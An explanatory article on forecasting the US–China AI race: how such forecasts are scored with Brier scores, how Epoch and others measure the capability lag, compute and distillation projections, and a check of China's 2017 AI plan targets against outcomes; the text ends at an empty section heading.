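# Geopolitical forecasting of AI: how national capability races and their political consequences are predicted, and why the predictions are fragile

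## What a geopolitical forecast of AI claims and how it is scored

Geopolitical forecasting of AI means predicting which countries will lead in artificial intelligence, how governments will react to new capabilities, and what political changes will follow. Intelligence analysts, think tanks, AI researchers and members of public forecasting websites make these predictions, most often about the United States and China. A geopolitical forecast is a claim about the future behaviour or relative power of states that later events can confirm or refute. For example, "A Chinese company will hold first place on a named test at the end of 2027" is a forecast, but "China will be a major force in AI" is too vague to count because almost any future would fit it.

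Nearly all of these forecasts use the terms compute, frontier model and lag. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 of these operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. The lag between two countries is the time from when one country's best model reaches a given level of capability to when the other's does.

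Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services to another country. The United States uses them to limit China's computing power, but AI capability can still spread without chip sales. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers set during training), so anyone can run or adapt it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also transfer capability cheaply.

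Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary enough to change the result of a forecast. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, describes it as the point when AI matches human capabilities, which does not specify which people or which tasks.

### From a technical advance to a political consequence

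Suppose an analyst forecasts that China will nationalise its leading AI laboratory by 31 December 2027. Nationalisation is a state response, meaning something a government does because of an AI advance, and the forecast therefore rests on several earlier claims. *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows an imagined American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese rival called DeepCent, tells a version of this story with every link in view:

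1. A technical advance occurs. In early 2026 OpenBrain's own AI makes its algorithmic research 50% faster.
2. The advance changes national capability. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and its best company trails OpenBrain by about six months.
3. The government perceives the change. Hawks in the Communist Party warn that the race can no longer be ignored, and a General Secretary who had distrusted software companies comes round.
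4. The government responds. In mid-2026 he sets the nationalisation of Chinese AI research in motion, and almost half of the country's AI compute goes to a collective led by DeepCent.
5. Political consequences follow. Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, and the intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model.

The nationalisation forecast concerns the fourth link. Its probability along this route is the product of four numbers, each conditional on the links before it. In an invented example, the advance has a 90% chance of happening in time, a 70% chance of then shifting the balance between the countries, a 60% chance of alarming Beijing if it does, and a 10% chance of leading an alarmed Beijing to take over the laboratory by the deadline. The result is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1, or just under 4%. Even if the analyst were certain of the first three links, the probability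 would be only 10%. Much of the public argument is about the second link (how large the American lead is), but this forecast depends far more on the fourth.

The third link is separate because governments act on what they believe. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives an example from each side. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with the American developer Anthropic over military uses of its models as proof that Washington would not let private safety commitments override national security. American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. Either belief could prompt a response even if the lag had not changed.

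Nationalisation could also come about by other routes, and their probabilities have to go into the total. The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- a laboratory becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example around Taiwan;
- an American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives do not align with the state's;
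- the state loses control over where the laboratories get their compute.

Only the fourth resembles the route in *AI 2027*, so finding that story implausible does not show that nationalisation is unlikely. The opposite mistake is probably more common. A story that includes a motive can feel more likely than the outcome alone, even though adding details cannot make it more probable.

The two works also disagree about the fourth link. In *AI 2027*, a takeover helps because scattered companies pool their researchers, data and chips. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to try tighter licensing, mandatory access and control over compute first, because a seized laboratory might lose its best engineers and slow down. The disagreement depends on whether Chinese leaders would value pooled compute above the private incentives that made the laboratories good, which neither work can determine from outside.

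### Making the claim checkable

These probabilities mean little until the analyst has said what would count as nationalisation. Lanir and Kahneman (2006), in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, describe a forecasting exercise they ran for Israel's foreign minister in which every event had to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone with perfect knowledge of the future could say without doubt whether it had happened.

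The nationalisation forecast fails as worded, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, shows why. The company first took outside money in June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of some 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang. Outside investors got no votes, except that stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein* reports that the state's AI investment fund bought its stake directly and has voting rights. Reuters could not independently confirm that report. The fund put in only about 980 million yuan, by the figures in 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, a Chinese-language news report. The same report says the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom joined 29 other investors in the second round, registered in November. Their joint holding vehicle owns about 17.3% of DeepSeek, also without votes.

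Whether China has begun to nationalise DeepSeek depends on what "nationalise" means. The state has not taken a majority stake or formally seized the company, but a state body acquired voting shares in June, if the report is right. The word could also mean that officials decide what the company releases and to whom, which a share register would not show. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum of controls, so a forecaster has to specify in advance which point on it counts as nationalisation.

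"Leading" is similarly ambiguous. In Jiang's figures, the leader by market value in June was Zhipu, at US$95 billion against DeepSeek's US$59 billion. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of questions for forecasters, counts a laboratory as leading if, within the last two years, it has carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at that time. Several companies could qualify at once, so "its leading laboratory" would need to become "any leading laboratory" or a name. The deadline needs care too, because the process in *AI 2027* starts in mid-2026 and escalates over a year, and a forecaster could date the event to its start or its end.

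### Four products that look alike

Four kinds of statements about the future are common, and different evidence counts against each. Readers often don't distinguish between them.

| Product | The nationalisation example | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated prediction | "China will nationalise DeepSeek by 31 December 2027." | The date passes without the event. |
| Probability | "There is a 10% chance that it will." | A bad score across many such forecasts. One outcome refutes only a forecast of 0% or 100%. |
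| Scenario | A story in which Beijing takes over DeepSeek after an American breakthrough. | Steps that contradict each other or known facts. If the story does not come true, that alone refutes nothing. |
| Conditional forecast | "If Washington takes over an American laboratory, there is a 30% chance that Beijing follows within a year." | Bad scores in cases where the condition came true. If it never does, no evidence counts. |

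State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. The prediction is bold and easy to understand, but it names two leaderboards only as examples, so a supporter could later claim success on a third. It also has no probability attached, so readers cannot judge how surprising a failure would be.

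A numerical probability fixes the last fault. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the American joint chiefs of staff in 1961 put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds than that. Forecasts about China often use such vague phrases. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, instead gave numerical probabilities for the question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The crowd's forecast was 83%, and the question resolved as "yes" in May 2024.

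Scenarios serve a different purpose. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends them for AI policy, describes scenario planning as a way to test a strategy against several plausible futures when nobody can say which will arrive. CFG, a European think tank, arranges its AI scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how few developers control it. In one of them, "The Plateau", a shortage of data holds models back and Europe gains ground as American investment stalls. A government can test its plans against that scenario without expecting it to happen. Convergence Analysis also cites a study by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 variables yield 15,116,544 combinations, which the researchers reduced to four scenarios. With so many possibilities, any single detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true exactly.

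*AI 2027* is both a scenario and a forecast. Its authors say that it depicts "one of many possible futures" and also that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Readers can miss this if they take the title as a dated prediction. A fair test would assess each claim separately and consider how much confidence the authors placed in it.

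Conditional forecasts are closest to what governments need, because they estimate what would follow from each choice. But such forecasts are hard to check. Metaculus (2023) built one on the question of whether China would have a frontier AI laboratory before 2026, asking when a weakly general AI would appear in each case. Once the laboratory question resolved "yes", the estimates for the "no" case could not be tested. In the Israeli exercise of 1975, 19 respondents judged the likelihood of 22 events, among them war with Syria and a change of regime in Egypt, under five possible outcomes of the peace talks. At most one outcome could occur, so most of the conditional estimates could never be tested.

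The respondents also found the task very hard, and Lanir lost some of his faith in the method because of it. Part of the difficulty is that an unlikely event would be evidence against the respondent's own view of the situation. Lanir and Kahneman told respondents that if a contingency they thought highly unlikely came about, their current picture was probably wrong. For example, someone who thinks China has almost no chance of overtaking the United States by 2028 might have to forecast how Washington would react if it did. They would have to predict American policy in a world where export controls may have failed or distillation may work far better than expected.

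### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. If governments had taken over 2 strategic technology firms in 200 firm-years (an invented figure), the base rate would be 1% a year, or about 2% over two years. The forecaster would then adjust that estimate for the evidence about DeepSeek. The choice of comparison class causes most of the error. Chinese technology companies, arms makers in wartime and firms with state shareholders would each give a different starting number. Convergence Analysis argues that many questions about advanced AI have no clear comparison class.

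Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it fell only half the time. Rain was more frequent when they gave it a higher probability, but their high estimates should have been lower.

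Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster who quotes the base rate every day can meet it without telling one day from another. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that also rewards telling cases apart. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

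Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Convergence Analysis gives a score of 0.207 for Metaculus's yes-or-no questions on AI. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who always says 90% averages 0.09 if nine in ten events occur, but 0.33 if only six in ten do, which is worse than always saying 50%. The two approaches score the same if seven in ten events occur.

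The score also gives forecasters who care about it a reason to state what they believe, even though exaggerating may gain political experts attention. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on the stated figure, and the first is smallest when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says 100% expects a worse score, 0.30 instead of 0.21.

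Always forecasting the base rate is a harder benchmark to beat than always forecasting 50%. In Brier's worked example, rain fell on 3 occasions out of 10. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095, so they contained information about which occasions would be wet. These figures are half of those Brier printed, because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gives a scale from 0 to 2. The two versions still cause confusion. Mellers and colleagues write out the two-sided sum for a 60% forecast that Syria's president would stay in power. If he stays, that sum is 0.32, but they print the one-sided result, 0.16. Scores from two sources can be compared only after checking which scale each one uses.

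For rare events, it takes a long time for scores to show which forecaster is better. Suppose one analyst gives the nationalisation of DeepSeek a 2% chance and another gives it 10%. If it does not happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.01, and both look excellent, although the second thought it five times as likely as the first did. Telling them apart would take dozens of comparable questions, and takeovers of AI laboratories are too rare to provide them. The earlier steps in the forecast provide more questions to score, such as whether a named American model passes a given test by June, whether a Chinese model matches it within six months, and whether Beijing issues new licensing rules within the year. If the first analyst does badly on those, readers have a reason to doubt the 2% estimate long before its deadline.

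## Measuring and projecting the gap between American and Chinese AI

Scoring a forecast about the American lead requires first choosing how to measure it. On 9 October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned of a gap of up to nine months. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because a gap in test scores and a gap in time can change independently. The best-documented estimate is seven months, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

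### From test scores to months

Epoch combines results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 and the GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. To turn scores into a lag between the two countries, Epoch follows these steps:

1. List the models that had their own country's highest score when they came out. Drop the earliest one for each country, because the data start in January 2023 and those two were probably behind the true frontier.
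2. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model so far.
3. Find the last day on which the best American model was no better than that. Scores within one point count as equal.
4. Count the time since that day, then average over all days.

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese AI models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

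On the last day of 2025, for example, the best Chinese score in Epoch's table was about 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 146.8. The last day on which American models were no better was therefore 15 April, which makes the lag eight and a half months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as level with o3. The lag would then have been measured from 8 July, just before xAI released Grok 4, and would have been under six months. Half a point is small compared with Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max, which runs from about 140 to 153, so the three-year average is much more reliable than any single day's figure.

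Under this rule the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops at once. At the end of November 2026 Epoch's series still stopped at December 2025, but Epoch had published newer scores in May. Under the same rule, those scores give a lag of about five months on 20 April 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6. Without a better Chinese model, the lag would have grown to more than six months by the end of May. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So the lag in 2026 was probably close to its earlier average.

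Epoch's scores for existing models can also change. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in the earlier table and 146.5 in the later one. Epoch dates models by public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American laboratories often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out, so it adds about two months to the lead.

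### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of who made them. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points and four months behind. This differs from the gap between China and the United States, though people often quote it as that. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Google also publishes some, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

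The two numbers seem inconsistent, because the frontier has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points should take 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Its scores are uncertain, so it redraws the benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the index each time, and checks which model scores higher. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws, even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining 0.4 months could easily come from the frontier moving in jumps, since the calculation assumes a steady rise.

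Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart. The same gap can therefore translate to 4, 6, 6.4 or 8.5 months. The strict rule suits a forecast of when China will have a model at least as good as a given American one. The 5% rule is better for forecasting the earliest date when the difference might be too small to detect.

Epoch put the gap for open-weight models at four months in 2026, up slightly from its earlier figure of three months. Its seven-month figure for the period up to 2025 is for China, so comparing it with the four-month figure would wrongly suggest that the gap had nearly halved.

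### Rival measures in 2026

News outlets reported several other estimates during the year. The Next Web (2026) reported the figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily reported those from Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covered work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* described an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox.

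| Date (2026) | Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Stanford | Users' votes between answers from American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Early in the year, May, September | Bloomberg Intelligence | "Performance" of the top models | 15%, 9%, 3% |
| By June | Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| By June | Tveit Ihle | The same on private tests | 8–10 months |
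| July | UK AISI | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months, from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| September | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 months |
| Late November | Tom's Hardware, naming no estimator | A possible future gap if distillation gets harder | Up to 9 months |

The percentages are the hardest to interpret. Stanford's 2.7% gap comes from Arena, a website where people see two answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese score, but Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. On the Elo scale that such ratings use, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56%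 of the time. That is a small edge in a single exchange, and it is weak evidence of how the models compare on long technical tasks. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that the AI Index nevertheless concluded that the performance gap "has effectively closed". The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those came from benchmark scores, so part of the apparent drop is due to the change of units.

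Tveit Ihle's results suggest that public tests overstate the abilities of Chinese models. The questions are available to everyone, and he thinks Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on them, possibly without meaning to. On private tests, the American lead was nearly twice as long as on public ones. An American government study in May found a similar gap. Epoch makes the same point about open-weight models and says its own estimate may therefore be too low.

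The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3, released in July, was comparable to the best American models. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Anyone forecasting how governments will react might care more about the cyber gap than about the average of many tests.

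### How the story turned in autumn 2026

The record-low gap and the reports of China falling behind came less than two months apart. The models changed in that time, but so did two other things.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that journalists often use to rank the two countries. On 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader. Artificial Analysis then moved to a new version of the index with different tests and made further changes in the weeks before the November report. Chinese models did slightly worse on added tests such as Omniscience, which measures how likely a model is to make things up. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The three-point and 18-point gaps are not directly comparable because they come from different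 sets of tests. Running the new models on the old tests would show how much of the increase came from the models themselves.

New American models also came out, while Zhipu reportedly postponed its releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware reasons that Fable 5.2 probably widened the six-to-seven-month gap that Epoch had found. It certainly widened the gap in points. But under Epoch's rule for countries, the lag is the time since American models passed the best Chinese score, so a new American model doesn't lengthen it. The lag grows only as time passes without a better Chinese model.

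Finally, expectations changed because the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American laboratories made distillation harder. Both measures mostly affect models that Chinese companies have not yet trained. The nine-month figure was a forecast of what might follow, but a reader who saw only the headline could mistake it for a measurement.

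The October story was no better supported. A Chinese state newspaper reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figures without explaining what they were percentages of. It linked the fall to 3% with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but also said that Artificial Analysis had scored some other Chinese models above DeepSeek. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, well below any test-based estimate. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the race itself changed direction in those weeks, although the restrictions on chips and distillation could well slow China down in 2027.

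### Projecting the lag from compute

Analysts forecast the gap between future models by comparing the resources available to build them. ChinaTalk describes one such forecast by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

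A simple formula reproduces these figures, though IFP may have used a more complicated one. Suppose every doubling of the compute ratio is worth the same number of months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation cuts the effective ratio from 16 to 4, which leaves two doublings, or 6.5 months:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio ÷ distillation multiplier)

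The formula makes it easy to see what happens if the assumptions are wrong.

| American compute advantage | No distillation | Distillation worth 2× the chips | Distillation worth 4× the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 4.3 months | 1.0 month |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 7.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 16 times | 13.0 months | 9.8 months | 6.5 months |

IFP's estimate of 6.5 months agrees with the lag that Epoch observed, but so do two other cells in the table. A fivefold advantage with no distillation gives 7.5 months, and so does a tenfold advantage with distillation worth twice the chips. The observed lag is therefore not enough to determine which of the three cases is right. If American companies stopped distillation altogether, the lag would stay at 7.5 months in the first of these two cases, rise to about 11 in the second, and reach 13 in IFP's.

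The compute ratio depends on what people count. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but China also buys, smuggles and rents American chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, and Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74%. Together, these estimates would put the national ratio at about six to one. Among individual companies, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

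A forecast about the best model should probably count the compute in a single project. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, used this argument to explain why its scenario has China only three to six months behind despite a fivefold American advantage in compute. It put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5–10% and DeepSeek at barely 1%. In the scenario, China offsets part of the American advantage by pooling its compute. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to production lines. A company with few of them can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many. Export controls would then affect how widely China can use AI more than whether it can train one very good model.

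Even with an agreed definition, nobody knows how much compute China has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. That total could therefore be from about 1.6 to 2.9 million H100 equivalents. If the laboratories' compute varied in proportion, this difference alone would move the projected lag by almost three months.

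The same formula can roughly check the November reports. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), a compilation of other organisations' figures, says IFP expected China to have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million in overseas clusters. Losing all the overseas chips would add about 1.8 months to the lag. If the benefit of distillation also fell from the equivalent of four times the chips to twice, that would add another 3.25 months. A nine-month lag in 2027 is quite plausible from a starting point of 6.5 months, if one measure half works or both work partly.

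The weakest assumption may be that a doubling always equals 3.25 months. If AI progress became twice as fast, American models would cover the same difference in capability in half the time, so the lag in months would halve without China getting any closer in capability. Epoch also points out that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best AI to speed up their own research, which could widen the difference in capability even if the compute ratio stayed fixed.

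### One quarter, one eighth or one twentieth

Estimates of the investment gap vary just as much. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* describes a report by a research team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. Major Chinese technology firms are projected to make about one-eighth as much capital expenditure as their American counterparts in 2026. The researchers counted more kinds of spending and estimated China's total at $220 billion, about a quarter of the American total of $840 billion. The Chinese figure consists of $160 billion in capital expenditure and $60 billion for training and running models.

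Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, over 20 times the disclosed Chinese amount. According to Business Today, the Index cautions that the Chinese figure probably understates the country's total investment, because much of the money there comes through state-backed funds.

If an analyst used investment as a stand-in for compute, the formula without distillation would give a lag of about 6.5 months for an investment ratio of four, 10 months for eight and 14 months for 20. A ratio of four would explain the whole observed lag, and distillation would seem to contribute nothing. The analyst's view of distillation's role, the most disputed question in the field, would then depend on how investment was counted.

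The broader count is better for judging how much of China's economy is turning towards AI, but less useful for predicting how capable its best model will be, because much of the money goes to things other than developing that model and Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most efficient chips. Some data centre spending may also be counted twice, first as capital spending and again as part of the cost of training and running models. The one-eighth figure leaves out startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which build some of China's best models.

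### Electricity, talent and data

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some forecasters expect this to decide the race. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks it matters little for now. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, and a data centre without advanced chips and memory cannot turn electricity into useful compute. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips. Electricity supply would be a better predictor if China had plenty of chips, or if American companies had chips they couldn't power.

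The evidence on talent is mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. She says Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Epoch finds a smaller difference for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. Talent is also hard to separate from compute, because researchers want chips for their experiments as well as money.

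Qian disputes the common argument that China's huge population and surveillance system give it more data to train on. She says laboratories in both countries begin with largely the same internet text, only about 1.1% of which is Chinese. More of the progress now comes from later training on specialised tasks. She cites an estimate that this stage used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Chinese suppliers of material for this training are behind. One Chinese team told the newsletter Interconnected that it had tried some and found the quality poor.

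This is one reason Chinese laboratories distil American models. A forecaster who subtracts months for China's weak data industry and then adds months for distillation has to be careful, because one effect of distillation is to make up for the missing data.

### How much distillation is worth

IFP's multiplier of four rests on little evidence. Some of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments using its R1 model to train smaller models. Epoch found that distillation in these experiments reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and by a factor of some hundreds or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest model scored 84% on MATH, against R1's 97%, but only 29% on the harder AIME competition, against R1's 80%. A forecaster could therefore get almost any multiplier by choosing the test. Epoch guesses that the saving for broad capabilities is several-fold,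 less than the tenfold needed to close the compute gap. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives an estimate close to IFP's, that the gap between American and Chinese AI could almost double without distillation.

ChinaTalk objects that distillation is only one advantage of coming second. A follower can also wait for the price of training data to fall, read about methods that worked, or hire people who know them. If IFP has attributed some of the gains from these other advantages to distillation, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag by less than 6.5 months.

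American companies are now trying to stop Chinese firms from distilling their models, which means training on the models' outputs. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since hidden more of its models' reasoning and stepped up detection, and it says early evidence shows that the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90–99%. The benefit to Chinese firms may fall by less. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion and a 99% cut would leave 1 billion. Matching the newest models probably takes much more data than distilling R1 did, so the defences could still work, but the result depends on which end of Anthropic's range is right. ChinaTalk adds that a model's actions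 remain visible when it writes code on a customer's machine, so Chinese laboratories can keep learning from them.

Anthropic has projected that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies. The lower end of its range is close to IFP's figure of 13 months. American laboratories would need about 170 times as much compute as Chinese ones to lead by 24 months under the formula, unless AI-assisted research also increased their lead.

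Forecasts that China will overtake the United States have the opposite weakness. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued from a gap of 4.4 months, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. But some of their speed comes from copying, and they cannot copy models that don't exist yet. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the Americans.

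Epoch does not expect the gap to narrow much over the next two to three years, but is less certain about later years because China may catch up in chipmaking. Copying also takes time, because a laboratory that learned everything from an American model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which takes perhaps three months in Epoch's illustration. If the lag on private tests stayed below three months, Chinese laboratories would probably be making many of their advances themselves.

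## Predictions about China's AI compared with what happened

Several well-known predictions about Chinese AI are now old enough to check. They came from China's government, an investor who works in both China and the United States, an American national security commission and three sceptical researchers. A forecast can be wrong about the direction, size or timing of a change, or about who achieves it. Getting the timing wrong often does less damage than getting the direction wrong, because a government that prepared for the change may only have prepared too early.

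### The 2017 plan and its targets

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan with targets for three dates. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives them in English:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
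| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A target differs from an ordinary forecast because the government that sets it can spend money to make it come true. But the drafters also argued that China's data, its huge demand for applications and its open market gave it a unique advantage. They acknowledged that China lacked original theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough top researchers.

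The plan correctly anticipated growth, but its industry target for 2025 looks far too low in hindsight. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and also above the target for 2030.

But the count may have become broader since 2017. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reported that a research institute under Li's ministry gave the same total for the whole AI industry, with applications making up 55% of it. The plan listed related industries separately. If all the applications belonged there, the core industry would be worth about 540 billion yuan, which would still meet the 2025 target but would be only a little over half of the 2030 target.

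Outside forecasts sometimes repeated the government's own targets. An earlier Bloomberg Intelligence report, covered in China Daily's *China's core AI industry to exceed $145b by 2030*, said the core industry could exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and AI-enabled industries 10 trillion, both of which are government targets. A reader who found the same numbers in both places might have taken them for two independent pieces of evidence.

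The technological goals are harder to score. The plan's drafters believed that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition in 2017, so by their own account the 2025 goal of leading in "some technologies" had already been met when they set it. They also wanted AI to be the main driving force of industrial upgrading by 2025. At the end of that year, just over 30% of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Li. That is a substantial share, but most manufacturers of that size had not adopted AI, so it was probably not yet the main force, and the target date seems to have been too early.

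### Forecasts that China would overtake

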